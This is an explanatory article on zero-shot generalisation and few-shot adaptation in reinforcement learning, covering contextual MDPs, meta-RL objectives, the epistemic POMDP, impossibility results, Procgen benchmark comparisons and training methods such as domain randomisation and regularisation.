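# Zero-shot generalisation and few-shot adaptation to unseen tasks in reinforcement learning

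## Tasks, episodes and the two settings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot simulation, and receives numerical rewards that measure how well it is doing. Researchers have traditionally trained and tested an agent in the same environment. More recently, many have studied whether an agent can also handle tasks it never met in training.

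In zero-shot generalisation, the agent has to act well on its first attempt at a new task, with no earlier data from that task. In few-shot adaptation, the agent gets a few attempts and is judged by how much it improves over them. An agent may have either ability without the other. For example, it may start well but never improve.

### The basic terms

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent chooses an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s, a)$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities and reward depend only on the current state and action. The definition in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) also includes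 a distribution over starting states, a horizon $T$ (the length of an attempt in steps) and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a reset into a starting state to the end. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

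where $\tau$ is the record of states, actions and rewards in that episode. With $\gamma$ below 1, a reward is worth less the later it comes. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one MDP.

Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as the image from one camera. The task is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP). Earlier observations can contain information that the current one lacks, so a good policy may need memory. The policy is often a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next.

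### A family of tasks

Defining unseen tasks requires a collection of tasks, some for training and some for testing. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the usual model of such a collection, in which a variable called the context selects one MDP from a family. The MDPs share the same states and actions, but their transition probabilities, rewards and starting states may differ. The paper gives the example of a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location or device. The context is the visitor's type, which stays fixed during a visit and which the site may have to infer from the pages the visitor opens.

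*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on this model. In its version, the context $c$ can be a random seed, an identification number or a vector of physical parameters, and it must stay fixed within an episode. The context determines the task, meaning one environment with one reward function. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the context into $c_d$ for the dynamics and $c_r$ for the reward. A task can therefore be new because the environment behaves differently, because the agent has to achieve something different, or both.

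Kirk and colleagues then choose one set of contexts for training and another for testing. Their running example is Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI in which a seed determines each level. Each game is a family, and each of its levels is a task. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, and its test score is its average return over the full distribution of levels. The training and test levels come from the same generator, but in other cases the training and test contexts come from different sources, as when an agent trains in a simulator and then has to control a real robot.

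How well an agent can perform depends a good deal on whether it can see the context. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example. The context is 0 or 1, the agent chooses action 0 or 1, and it earns a reward of 1 only when its action differs from the context. The state looks the same in both contexts, so only a policy that also sees the context can always choose correctly. However, the observations may reveal a context that the agent is not given explicitly. A Procgen agent, for example, does not receive the seed, but it sees the level on the screen.

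Suppose an agent enters a room it has never been in. The room contains eight identical boxes, one of which holds a reward of 1 while the others are empty. In each episode the agent opens one box, and a reset then closes the box and restores the reward. The reward stays in the same box for the agent's whole lifetime in the room. A lifetime is all the episodes an agent gets on one task, with its memory kept between them. Each box is equally likely to hold the reward, and earlier rooms offer no hint about which one does. The reward's location is part of a hidden context, and the return of every episode is 0 or 1. The room is a simple multi-armed bandit, a problem without changing states in which the agent repeatedly picks among options whose rewards it does not know.

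### Two objectives

Kirk and colleagues call their formal problem zero-shot policy transfer. The agent learns from a limited number of steps and episodes on the training tasks, and its score is the expected return of a single episode on the test tasks. The corresponding objective for few-shot adaptation comes from meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one quickly. In a common notation, with $\tau_h$ for episode number $h$ of a lifetime and the count starting at 0, the two objectives are

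$$J_{\text{zero-shot}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau_0) \,\big|\, \pi, c\,\big]\Big]$$

$$J_{\text{meta-RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_h) \,\Big|\, f_\theta, M\Big]\Big]$$

In the first line, the outer average is over test contexts and the inner average is over chance events within the episode. The second line, which follows Beck and colleagues, averages over tasks $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$. It uses a learning procedure $f_\theta$ in place of a single policy. This procedure maps the agent's experience so far in its lifetime to the policy to use next. Training across many tasks adjusts the parameters $\theta$.

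$H$ is the number of episodes in the lifetime. $K$, the "shot", is the number of free exploration episodes before returns begin to count. If $K = 0$, every reward counts from the first step. If $K$ is larger, the agent can use its first episodes to learn as much as possible about the task, however low their returns. Beck and colleagues note that the choice of $K$ changes what the agent learns to do, because a free exploration period lets it take risks with less penalty.

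Two well-known algorithms use different values of $K$. RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network to maximise the return over the whole lifetime, so $K = 0$. The simplest form of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) uses one episode to update the policy's parameters and counts only the return from the next, so $K = 1$ and $H = 2$.

| $K$ | $H$ | Episodes that count | Corresponding setting | In the eight-box room |
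|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the first and only one | zero-shot policy transfer | one opening, scored |
| 0 | 8 | all eight | RL², with a lifetime of eight episodes | eight openings, all scored |
| 1 | 2 | the second | simplest form of MAML | one free opening, one scored |
| 7 | 8 | the eighth | seven-shot adaptation | seven free openings, one scored |

With $K = 0$ and $H = 1$, the meta-RL sum is just the return of the first episode, and the two objectives coincide if the tasks come from the same test distribution. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) describe the same link in *AMAGO* in terms of the environment. A contextual MDP is a zero-shot problem if the context changes after every episode, and a meta-RL problem if it stays the same for several. When $H$ is raised at $K = 0$, early exploration can be worthwhile because the agent may recover in the next episode the return it gives up in this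 one. When $H$ reaches the hundreds or more, Beck and colleagues call the setting many-shot meta-RL, and the problem starts to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch.

An agent can score highly on the meta-RL sum without adapting, by earning the maximum return in its first episode and then repeating the same behaviour. Detecting adaptation therefore requires comparing returns from one episode to the next.

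Papers in this area use the same terms to mean different things. Duan and colleagues call a single attempt at a task an "episode" and the whole series of episodes on that task a "trial". *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reverses the two terms, using "episode" for the series and "trial" for the single attempt. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues use the letter $k$ both for the number of attempts whose returns add up and for the number of free attempts before a scored one.

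### Learning inside the first episode

In zero-shot policy transfer, the agent can still learn while it acts. Kirk and colleagues let the policy depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, and they accept adaptation within that episode if it raises the return. Their objective excludes only learning whose benefit comes in a later episode.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) draws the same boundary, using the phrase "zero practice shots", and gives examples from robotics. In UP-OSI, one network estimates the hidden physical context from the robot's recent movements and passes the estimate to the policy. If the estimate takes less time than an episode, the robot can adjust to unfamiliar dynamics during its first attempt. Rapid Motor Adaptation combines this idea with training across randomly varied physics, and covers cases such as broken joints and legs.

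A maze task from Duan and colleagues illustrates the boundary between zero-shot generalisation and few-shot adaptation. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a target and loses 0.04 at every step, and both maze and target stay the same for several episodes. If the agent finds the target during the first episode by searching the corridors and remembering dead ends, the return from that episode counts as zero-shot, even though the agent has learned a great deal about the maze. Heading straight for the target in the second episode is few-shot adaptation.

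The length of an episode therefore affects how much learning a zero-shot score can reflect. Hallak and colleagues note that a very short episode may end before the agent can identify the context, and suggest that the agent should then aim for the best worst-case result across contexts. Identifying the context matters much more in a long episode, because the agent has more time left to use that knowledge. Attempts in the DeepMind team's environment last 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 decisions, which leaves plenty of time to learn before the first reset.

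Beck and colleagues show that an entire lifetime is formally a single episode of a larger POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the task. Under this description, an RL² agent only ever has one episode. Only the reset still distinguishes an episode from a lifetime. It ends an attempt, undoes its consequences and lets the agent try the same task again with what it now knows. The eight-box room avoids this complication because an episode consists of opening one box, which leaves no time to learn anything that could improve that episode.

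### What the agent receives, and what "zero-shot" means

Agents also differ in what they know about a test task before their returns begin to count. Some receive only their ordinary observations, as in Procgen. Others also receive a task description, which is anything that tells them which task they face before they act, such as a goal, an instruction or a vector of parameters. In the eight-box room, the description could be a note reading "third from the left". Beck and colleagues observe that multi-task reinforcement learning, where the agent always has such a description, generalises zero-shot by definition, because the description doesn't depend on anything the agent does at test time. The description has to be informative. A bare task number that never occurred in training may be useless.

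The agent may instead receive reward-labelled data, which is a set of states labelled with the reward each would earn in the new task. Or it may have only its own episodes, in which it must choose what to try. These sources can be combined. The DeepMind team's agent, for example, receives an encoded goal, but the rules by which objects in its world transform one another may be partly or wholly hidden, and it gets several attempts to discover them.

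Researchers have called nearly all of these arrangements "zero-shot". Kirk and colleagues list data from the test tasks and descriptions of their contexts among the ways to relax their zero-shot assumption, whereas Beck and colleagues use the term for the case where the agent has a description. The DeepMind team calls it "zero-shot prompting" when it shows its agent a demonstration.

"Zero-shot RL" is the term most likely to mislead. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a family of MDPs that share dynamics but differ in reward function. The agent trains without knowing which reward functions it will be given, and must then produce a policy for a new one without further training, planning or "substantial computation", a limit that Di Ventura and colleagues concede is vague. "Zero" here refers to further training,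 and the agent may still need data. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025), the new reward function is given either as an explicit function of the state or as a small set of reward-labelled states. Jeen's thesis uses "zero-shot" both for this procedure and for acting well with no practice.

Behaviour foundation models are agents that train without rewards and infer the objective afterwards, usually from such labelled data. For this reason, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues say that zero-shot RL is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense of a first attempt with no prior data. In the eight-box room, labels for all eight boxes would show the agent where the reward is before it had opened any of them.

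## Why performance on first exposure has a limit

An agent may do badly on its first attempt at a task because it learned too little in training, which more training tasks or a better algorithm can often fix. It may also do badly because nothing it has seen so far reveals what the task requires. No algorithm can make up for this missing information, so there is a limit to the return an agent can achieve in the first episode.

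### The first episode in the eight-box room

Suppose a policy opens box $i$ with probability $q_i$ in its first episode in the eight-box room. Each box is equally likely to hold the reward, so the policy succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \tfrac{1}{8}\, q_i = \tfrac{1}{8},$$

because the $q_i$ add up to 1. Every policy therefore has the same success rate. It makes no difference whether the agent always opens the leftmost box or picks one at random, or whether it has trained in ten rooms or ten million. If the agent also has a note reading "third from the left", and has learned in training to follow such notes, it succeeds every time.

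Memory cannot help when the agent may open only one box, but it can in a longer episode. Suppose an episode allows up to three openings and ends as soon as the agent finds the reward. Each opened box closes at once and looks the same as before. An agent with memory can open three different boxes, so it succeeds with probability $3/8 = 0.375$. An agent without memory sees the same eight closed boxes each time and has to choose with the same probabilities. If it picks uniformly at random, it succeeds with probability $1 - (7/8)^3 \approx 0.330$. No other memoryless policy does better, because the average probability of failure, $\tfrac18\sum_i (1-q_i)^3$, where $q_i$ is the probability of choosing box $i$, is smallest when all the $q_i$ are equal.

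| Openings allowed | Same box every time | Random box every time | New box every time | With the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.330 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.656 | 1 | 1 |

In a fully observed MDP, there is always an optimal deterministic policy, so an agent gains nothing by acting at random. A memoryless agent in this room does benefit from randomness, because a deterministic one would keep returning to the same wrong box. Visible traces can replace memory. If opened boxes stayed open, even a memoryless agent could open three different ones. With a visible step counter, it could open the first box at step 1, the second at step 2 and so on.

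### The principle of unchanged optimality

Different rooms require different actions in situations that look the same to the agent. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argued that benchmarks for generalisation should avoid such conflicts. They proposed an informal design rule that a single policy should be optimal for every training and test task.

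Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer, satisfies the rule almost by default. For example, a picture cannot have both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label, so one function can in principle label every picture correctly. Some families of reinforcement learning tasks also satisfy the rule. The platform game CoinRun varies the textures of its levels, but a new texture does not change the best move. Tasks that differ only in a random starting position satisfy it too, since a policy that is optimal from every position is optimal in each task.

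Irpan and Song use an example from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use for simple robots, to show how the principle fails when gravity or friction varies between tasks. In many MuJoCo tasks, the agent observes only the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. It could infer gravity from acceleration, but it can't work out acceleration from a velocity reading at a single moment. A network that acts only on the current observation therefore has to respond to the same observation in the same way under weak and strong gravity, even though the best movements differ.

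The remedy is to give the policy whatever it needs to predict the best action. The most direct way is to add the hidden parameter to the state, which makes one policy optimal for all the tasks again. Irpan and Song also list ways to use the agent's history, such as giving the policy the last few frames or using a recurrent network. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) treats hidden physical parameters as a form of partial observability that a policy with memory can, in principle, handle.

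Giving the agent its history helps less than giving it the parameter, because the agent has to act before it has any history. In the room with three openings, an agent that remembers everything succeeds 37.5% of the time, whereas the best policy for each room always succeeds. This disadvantage is probably negligible for a robot that can sense a floor's friction within a fraction of a second.

Breaking the principle also distorts training. Suppose an agent trains in only three rooms that it cannot tell apart, and the reward is in box 2 in one room and in box 5 in the other two. The policy with the highest average training return always opens box 5. With one opening per episode, it succeeds in 2/3 of the training rooms but in only 1/8 of new ones. The generalisation gap, which is the average return on training tasks minus the average return on test tasks, is about 0.54 here. As the number of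 training rooms grows, the rewards become more evenly spread across the boxes, and the best possible training score falls towards 1/8. The gap closes only because training performance drops. Irpan and Song describe the same pattern in general terms: with few tasks, the agent learns what suits some of them, and with many, it tends towards a poor compromise.

### Uncertainty left by a finite training set

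The box room hides the reward's location by design, but in 2021 Dibya Ghosh and colleagues showed that a similar problem arises even when the agent sees the full state at every step. They called this problem the epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge rather than from chance in the environment.

Their argument begins with an agent that has trained on $N$ tasks, $M_1$ to $M_N$. The data $\mathcal{D}$ from these tasks may determine exactly how to behave in them, but they usually leave several possibilities open about a task the agent has never met. In Bayesian terms, there is a posterior distribution $p(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ over what the new task might be. During the test episode one of these candidates is the real task, and it stays the same throughout. The agent sees the current state but cannot tell which candidate it is in, so it does not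 know for certain where its actions lead or what they earn. A fixed hidden variable of this kind turns an MDP into a POMDP. Ordinary training and the epistemic POMDP therefore have different objectives:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi, M_i\big]$$

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,G(\tau)\,\big|\,\pi, M\big]\Big]$$

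A policy can maximise $J_{\text{train}}$ and still do badly on $J_{\text{epistemic}}$. By the end of training, the agent may have learned its training tasks so well that it never needs to check a guess or recover from a wrong one, but it may need to do both on a new task.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an image-guessing game. The agent sees a picture and names a label. The episode ends if the label is right; otherwise the agent loses some reward and guesses again from the same picture. Once an agent has memorised the labels of its training pictures, the optimal training policy is to name the right label immediately, which requires neither remembering earlier guesses nor choosing at random. Given a new picture, that policy may name a wrong label, and because the picture does not change, it repeats that label until time runs out.

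Suppose an agent must keep guessing what a new picture shows until it is right, and the training data leave a 60% chance that it is a shirt and a 40% chance that it is a coat. A policy that always answers "shirt" finishes on the first guess in 60% of cases and never finishes in the rest. An agent with memory can answer "shirt" and then "coat", which takes 1.4 guesses on average. An agent without memory that answers "shirt" with probability $p$ needs $0.6/p + 0.4/(1-p)$ guesses on average, with a minimum of about 1.98 when $p$ is near 0.55. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because it answers only once per picture, so the most probable label is its best answer.

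In the guessing game, the picture contains the answer, and with enough training pictures the agent could learn to read it. Its ceiling on new pictures therefore rises as the training set grows. In the box room, by contrast, the ceiling stays at 1/8 because the observation does not contain the information the agent needs.

### Ensembles and exploration on Procgen

A neural network cannot compute $p(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ exactly for a family of video game levels, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it with an ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same purpose. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains each policy on a different subset of the training levels and penalises disagreement between the policies. If they still disagree on a new level, the agent in effect chooses among their actions at random, which can stop it from repeating a mistake.

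In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) compared LEEP and their own method, ExpGen, with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on all 16 Procgen games. Each agent trained under the standard protocol. The table gives average training and test scores for five of the games.

| Game | PPO, training / test | LEEP, training / test | ExpGen, training / test |
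|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 9.6 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 / 2.4 | 7.1 / 4.5 | 9.4 / 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 / 2.9 | 8.9 / 4.9 | 7.0 / 6.0 |
| Miner | 11.3 / 7.8 | 1.9 / 1.1 | 9.0 / 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 5.3 / 3.2 | 34.3 / 31.0 |

LEEP scored higher than PPO on test levels in Maze, Heist and BigFish, and lower in the other 13 games. It barely learned the training levels of Miner and StarPilot, so its results in those two games are not good evidence against the epistemic POMDP. They do show that an algorithm based on a sound account of the problem can still learn poorly.

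ExpGen keeps the ensemble but replaces the random choice with deliberate exploration. It trains ten networks on the game's reward and another network, which has memory, on an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the episode. On a test level, the agent follows the ten networks when enough of them agree (at least six in Maze). Otherwise it explores for a few steps, after which the networks may agree again. Exploration carried over to new levels far better than reward-seeking. In Maze, the exploration network's own score fell by 1.7% between training and test levels, while the score of a network trained on the game's reward fell by 38.8%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on the game's reward learns specific routes, which are easy to memorise.

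Control experiments help show where ExpGen's improvement comes from. When the agent took a random action after each disagreement, its test score in Maze was 6.2, close to LEEP's 6.6 and well below ExpGen's 8.3. Adding memory to PPO did not help either, with a score of 5.4. In another experiment, the researchers hid the walls and the goal, so that the agent saw only its own position, and trained a recurrent network on 128 of these mazes. It succeeded in 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. The network had learned to identify which training maze it was in and follow the route it had learned for that maze. Ordinary training therefore does not necessarily teach an agent with memory to search, even though it is able to.

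The Maze results also show that a low test score does not by itself mean the limit is low. PPO and ExpGen trained on the same 200 levels, so a higher score than PPO's 5.6 was possible with those levels. Too little training does not explain PPO's low score either, since its test score was still only 5.8 after 50 million steps, twice the standard number, compared with 6.8 for LEEP and 8.3 for ExpGen. The screen shows the whole maze, and an agent that could always find its way from the image would score 10.

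Exploration within the first episode is also limited, because an agent can learn from a mistake during that episode only if it can continue afterwards. Zisselman and colleagues caution that in some domains a single wrong action can lead to disaster.

### Optimal for each task or optimal on average

Whether a zero-shot policy counts as optimal depends on what one compares it with. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, distinguish two standards. Let $V_M^{\pi}$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $M$, let $\pi^*_M$ be the best policy for that one task, and let $\bar\pi$ be the single policy with the highest average return across the distribution of tasks. A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal for each task (in their terms, "in instance") if

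$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\,V_M^{\pi^*_M} - V_M^{\pi}\,\big] \le \epsilon ,$$

and $\epsilon$-optimal on average ("in expectation") if

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\,V_M^{\bar\pi} - V_M^{\pi}\,\big] \le \epsilon .$$

Both formulas average over tasks, but the comparison policy in the upper one can change from task to task, as if it were given each task's identity. When the principle of unchanged optimality holds, one policy is best in every task and the two standards coincide. In the original eight-box room, with one opening per episode, any policy is optimal on average but falls short of the per-task optimum by $1 - 1/8 = 7/8$.

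Ye and colleagues prove that an agent cannot always reach the per-task optimum if it cannot interact with the test task beforehand. There is a set of tasks for which, whenever each task has a positive probability, every policy falls short of that optimum by at least some fixed amount $\epsilon_0 > 0$ on average (Proposition 3.2).

Two tasks with opposed best actions, as in Biedenkapp's example, are enough to see why. Tasks A and B have one state and last one step. Going left pays 1 in A and nothing in B, and going right pays 1 in B and nothing in A. The agent meets A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. It cannot tell them apart, so it goes left with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected return is

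$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q) \;\le\; \max(p,\,1-p).$$

The best policy for each task earns 1. The shortfall is therefore at least $1 - \max(p, 1-p)$, the probability of the rarer task. At $p = 1/2$, the shortfall is exactly 1/2 for every policy.

The full proof covers any number of tasks, each with a different rewarded action. If task $i$ has probability $p_i$, the shortfall is at least $1 - \max_i p_i$. With eight equally likely tasks this bound is 7/8, as in the box room, and it approaches 1 as the number of equally likely tasks grows. This holds even if the agent knows the distribution exactly, so a larger training set would not help. The shortfall depends heavily on the distribution, though. If A occurs 99% of the time, an agent that always goes left falls short by only 0.01.

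The average standard is attainable. Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy that is $\epsilon$-optimal on average, using a number of training tasks that grows as $\log \mathcal{N} / \epsilon^2$. Here $\mathcal{N}$ is roughly the number of meaningfully different policies the agent can choose from. Halving the permitted error thus takes about four times as many tasks, the same ratio as for examples in supervised learning. But the best average policy may be poor, as in the box room. To reach the per-task optimum, the agent has to interact with the test task, and Ye and colleagues also bound the return it loses while doing so.

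The choice of standard depends partly on where one draws the boundary of a task. Irpan and Song note that people can reasonably disagree about whether a random feature varies within one environment or distinguishes several. If the eight-box room is a single environment that places the reward at random at the start of an episode, then 1/8 is the optimal return for that episode, not a failure to generalise. A similar choice arises when researchers train a "teacher" policy that sees the full state and then a "student" that sees less. In *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), "optimal" refers to the student's best policy given its observations, because the teacher's optimum is "generally unattainable for the student".

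Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. They reason that the impossibility result also holds here, since learning offline is harder than learning by interaction, so they aim for the best average policy. They also find that an agent can miss even this target if the records do not show which task each one came from, because the merged data then look to a learner that ignores task identity as though they came from one "average" task.

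Their example has two tasks and three actions. The players who produced the data knew how to play each task, so they took the upper and lower actions only in the task where each earns a reward. In the merged data both actions always earn 1, while the middle action earns nothing. A learner that relies on these data chooses the upper or lower action and earns 0 on average across the two tasks. Always taking the middle action would earn 0.5. Wang and colleagues propose algorithms that keep the records of different tasks separate and treat actions the data rarely cover with caution. Measured against the best average policy, the error of these algorithms has one part that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows and another that depends on how well the data cover good behaviour.

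### How far the impossibility result reaches

Proposition 3.2 shows only that a shortfall is possible, and its proof depends on tasks that look identical. If a lamp is green in task A and red in task B, a policy that sees the lamp can go left on green and right on red, which is optimal in both tasks and removes the shortfall. A description of the task has the same effect. Ye and colleagues account for this by restricting their conclusion to agents without "special knowledge on the structure" of the tasks. The proposition therefore has little bearing on Procgen mazes, where the level is visible on the screen, or on agents that receive an informative instruction. Such agents may still fail on a new task, but because of what they did or did not learn from their finite training set.

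The one-step proof also leaves the agent no time to learn within the episode. Suppose the agent must choose left or right 100 times in one episode, still without knowing whether it is in A or B, and the two are equally likely. If it cannot remember earlier rewards, its expected total reward is 50 out of 100. An agent with memory can try left once, see whether it is rewarded, and choose correctly from then on. Its expected total is 99.5, half a point below the per-task optimum. The policies that Ye and colleagues consider depend on the current state and step number, not on past rewards, and Wang and colleagues also look for a single policy without such memory. Over long episodes, a policy with memory may therefore do better than the policy with the best average return in either paper. This requires that early mistakes lose little reward, and memory would not help if the first wrong choice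 ended the episode.

Theoretical work has given positive guarantees for families of tasks without such conflicts. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that are symmetric versions of one another. In one example, a robot arm must move its hand to a goal. The arm's shoulder is at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the goal in the four training tasks, and can be at any angle in the test tasks. The best joint movements are the same at every angle, so one policy is optimal for all the tasks.

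Their method first trains an agent in the usual way. Several new networks then learn to copy its behaviour, a process called policy distillation, and the final policy averages their outputs. Weltevrede and colleagues prove a bound on how far this policy's return can fall below the optimum in the test tasks. The bound depends on how closely the training tasks cover the symmetry:

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert ,$$

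where $G$ is the full set of symmetries, $B$ is the subset that occurs in training, and $\psi$ turns each symmetry into a matrix. For simple rotations in a plane, $\kappa$ is about 0.77 with four evenly spaced training angles and about 0.39 with eight. A larger ensemble tightens the bound, as does copying the agent's behaviour in a more varied set of states. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, but in the experiments both measures also helped where the assumptions did not hold. None of this contradicts Proposition 3.2, because the assumption of a shared optimal policy excludes opposed tasks from the start.

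*Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies the case in which the best actions may differ between tasks but the agent can see the context. The aim is a policy $\pi(a \mid c, s)$ that is near-optimal across a set of contexts not covered in training, possibly after training on a single context. The agent does not have to infer which task it is in, but it must still know how to act when the value of $c$ is new. Training data provide no information about a new value without some assumption about how rewards and dynamics change with $c$, so the analysis makes structural assumptions about the family of tasks.

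## Training an agent to act well on first exposure

An agent with no data from the test task must rely on what it learned in training and what it observes during the episode. Kirk and colleagues point out that for some families of tasks, generalising is impossible without strong prior knowledge of the new tasks. Developers therefore have to supply a connection between training and test tasks, such as a large sample of training tasks from the same source as the test tasks, a rule about which differences don't matter, or a description of the new task.

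Kirk and colleagues also give two reasons to accept so strict a setting. Reinforcement learning is often too slow or too dangerous to start from scratch in the real world, so a robot or vehicle has to behave reasonably as soon as it is deployed. And if a policy needs an expensive safety audit, every later update might require another one.

### More training levels

The simplest method is to train on more tasks. The learning algorithm stays the same, but developers need a program that can generate tasks. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark and measured how many levels an agent needs to generalise. PPO agents were trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested on new levels. In almost every game, agents with few training levels overfitted strongly, scoring far better on those levels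 than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this gap.

These agents played the harder version of the games for 200 million steps. For the easy version, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours per game on a graphics processor instead of 24. Because this protocol uses easier games and fewer steps, the figure of 10,000 levels may not apply to it. For the hard version, they recommended 500 training levels, close to the point where agents begin to generalise.

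In many games, the score on the training levels also rose as the training set grew past a certain size. What an agent learns on one Procgen level can help on another, unlike in the eight-box room. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an "implicit curriculum" in the larger sets.

More practice does not make up for a lack of variety. In another experiment, agents played the same levels in a fixed order, moving on only after completing each one. They became good at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Shuffling the levels revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. Network size also affected performance. With 500 training levels, larger networks scored better on new levels, while a small, older design almost completely failed to train.

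A generator only helps with the kinds of variation it produces, so a million Procgen mazes would not prepare an agent for a maze with locked doors. One response is to automate the design of the games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent receives a written description of a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles, and builds games that require it, along with programs that check whether a player has succeeded. Using 150.3 hours of synthetic play in Minecraft and Roblox, and no human demonstrations, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to follow instructions. It was then tested zero-shot in ViZDoom, which is based on the shooter *Doom*, and in a set of games built with Unreal Engine 5.

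### Randomised simulators

For robots, the usual generator is a physics simulator. In domain randomisation, developers choose which properties to vary and over what range, and the simulator draws new values for each episode. For example, friction might vary between 0.2 and 1.0 instead of staying at 0.6. Kirk and colleagues describe the hope that a wide range of simulated contexts makes it more likely that the real one is close to some of them.

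Training a policy in simulation with varied physical properties fails if the real robot differs in a way that nobody thought to vary, such as a delay in its motors. Wide ranges can also take a lot of training to cover, since five properties with ten values each already give 100,000 combinations. The exact friction is available in a simulator but not on a real floor, so a policy that relies on this number in training will not have it at test time. A policy trained without it has to infer the friction or settle for behaviour that works acceptably across the whole range.

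### Augmentation and regularisation

Data augmentation makes the existing training data more varied. The developer supplies a transformation that should not change the best action, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or altering its colours, and the agent also trains on the transformed copies. Kirk and colleagues give the example of stacking blocks, where colour has no effect on the physics. An agent trained on blocks in many random colours is less likely to fail when it encounters a new colour.

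The transformation has to be harmless in the given task. In the Procgen game Heist, keys open locks of the same colour, so recolouring objects independently would remove information the agent needs. Mirroring the image of a platform game turns a jump to the right into a jump to the left, so the recorded action has to change too. Even a harmless transformation helps only with the variation it imitates, so recolouring a maze doesn't teach an agent to deal with a new layout.

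Regularisation requires no such knowledge of the task. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\Omega$ measures something undesirable, such as large weights or a needlessly complicated function, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A simple rule like "move towards the exit" is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of 200 levels than a memorised list of routes. However, the penalty cannot identify which simple rule will work on new levels. If $\lambda$ is too large, the agent also performs badly in training, which may shrink the generalisation gap without raising the test score.

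Regularisation was still producing gains on Procgen in 2026. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) added a complexity penalty to PPO's policy network and trained on 500 hard levels. Generalisation improved in all four games tested, with higher final performance in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot and faster learning in Jumper. Procgen has 16 games, so these results do not show how the method would do on the whole suite.

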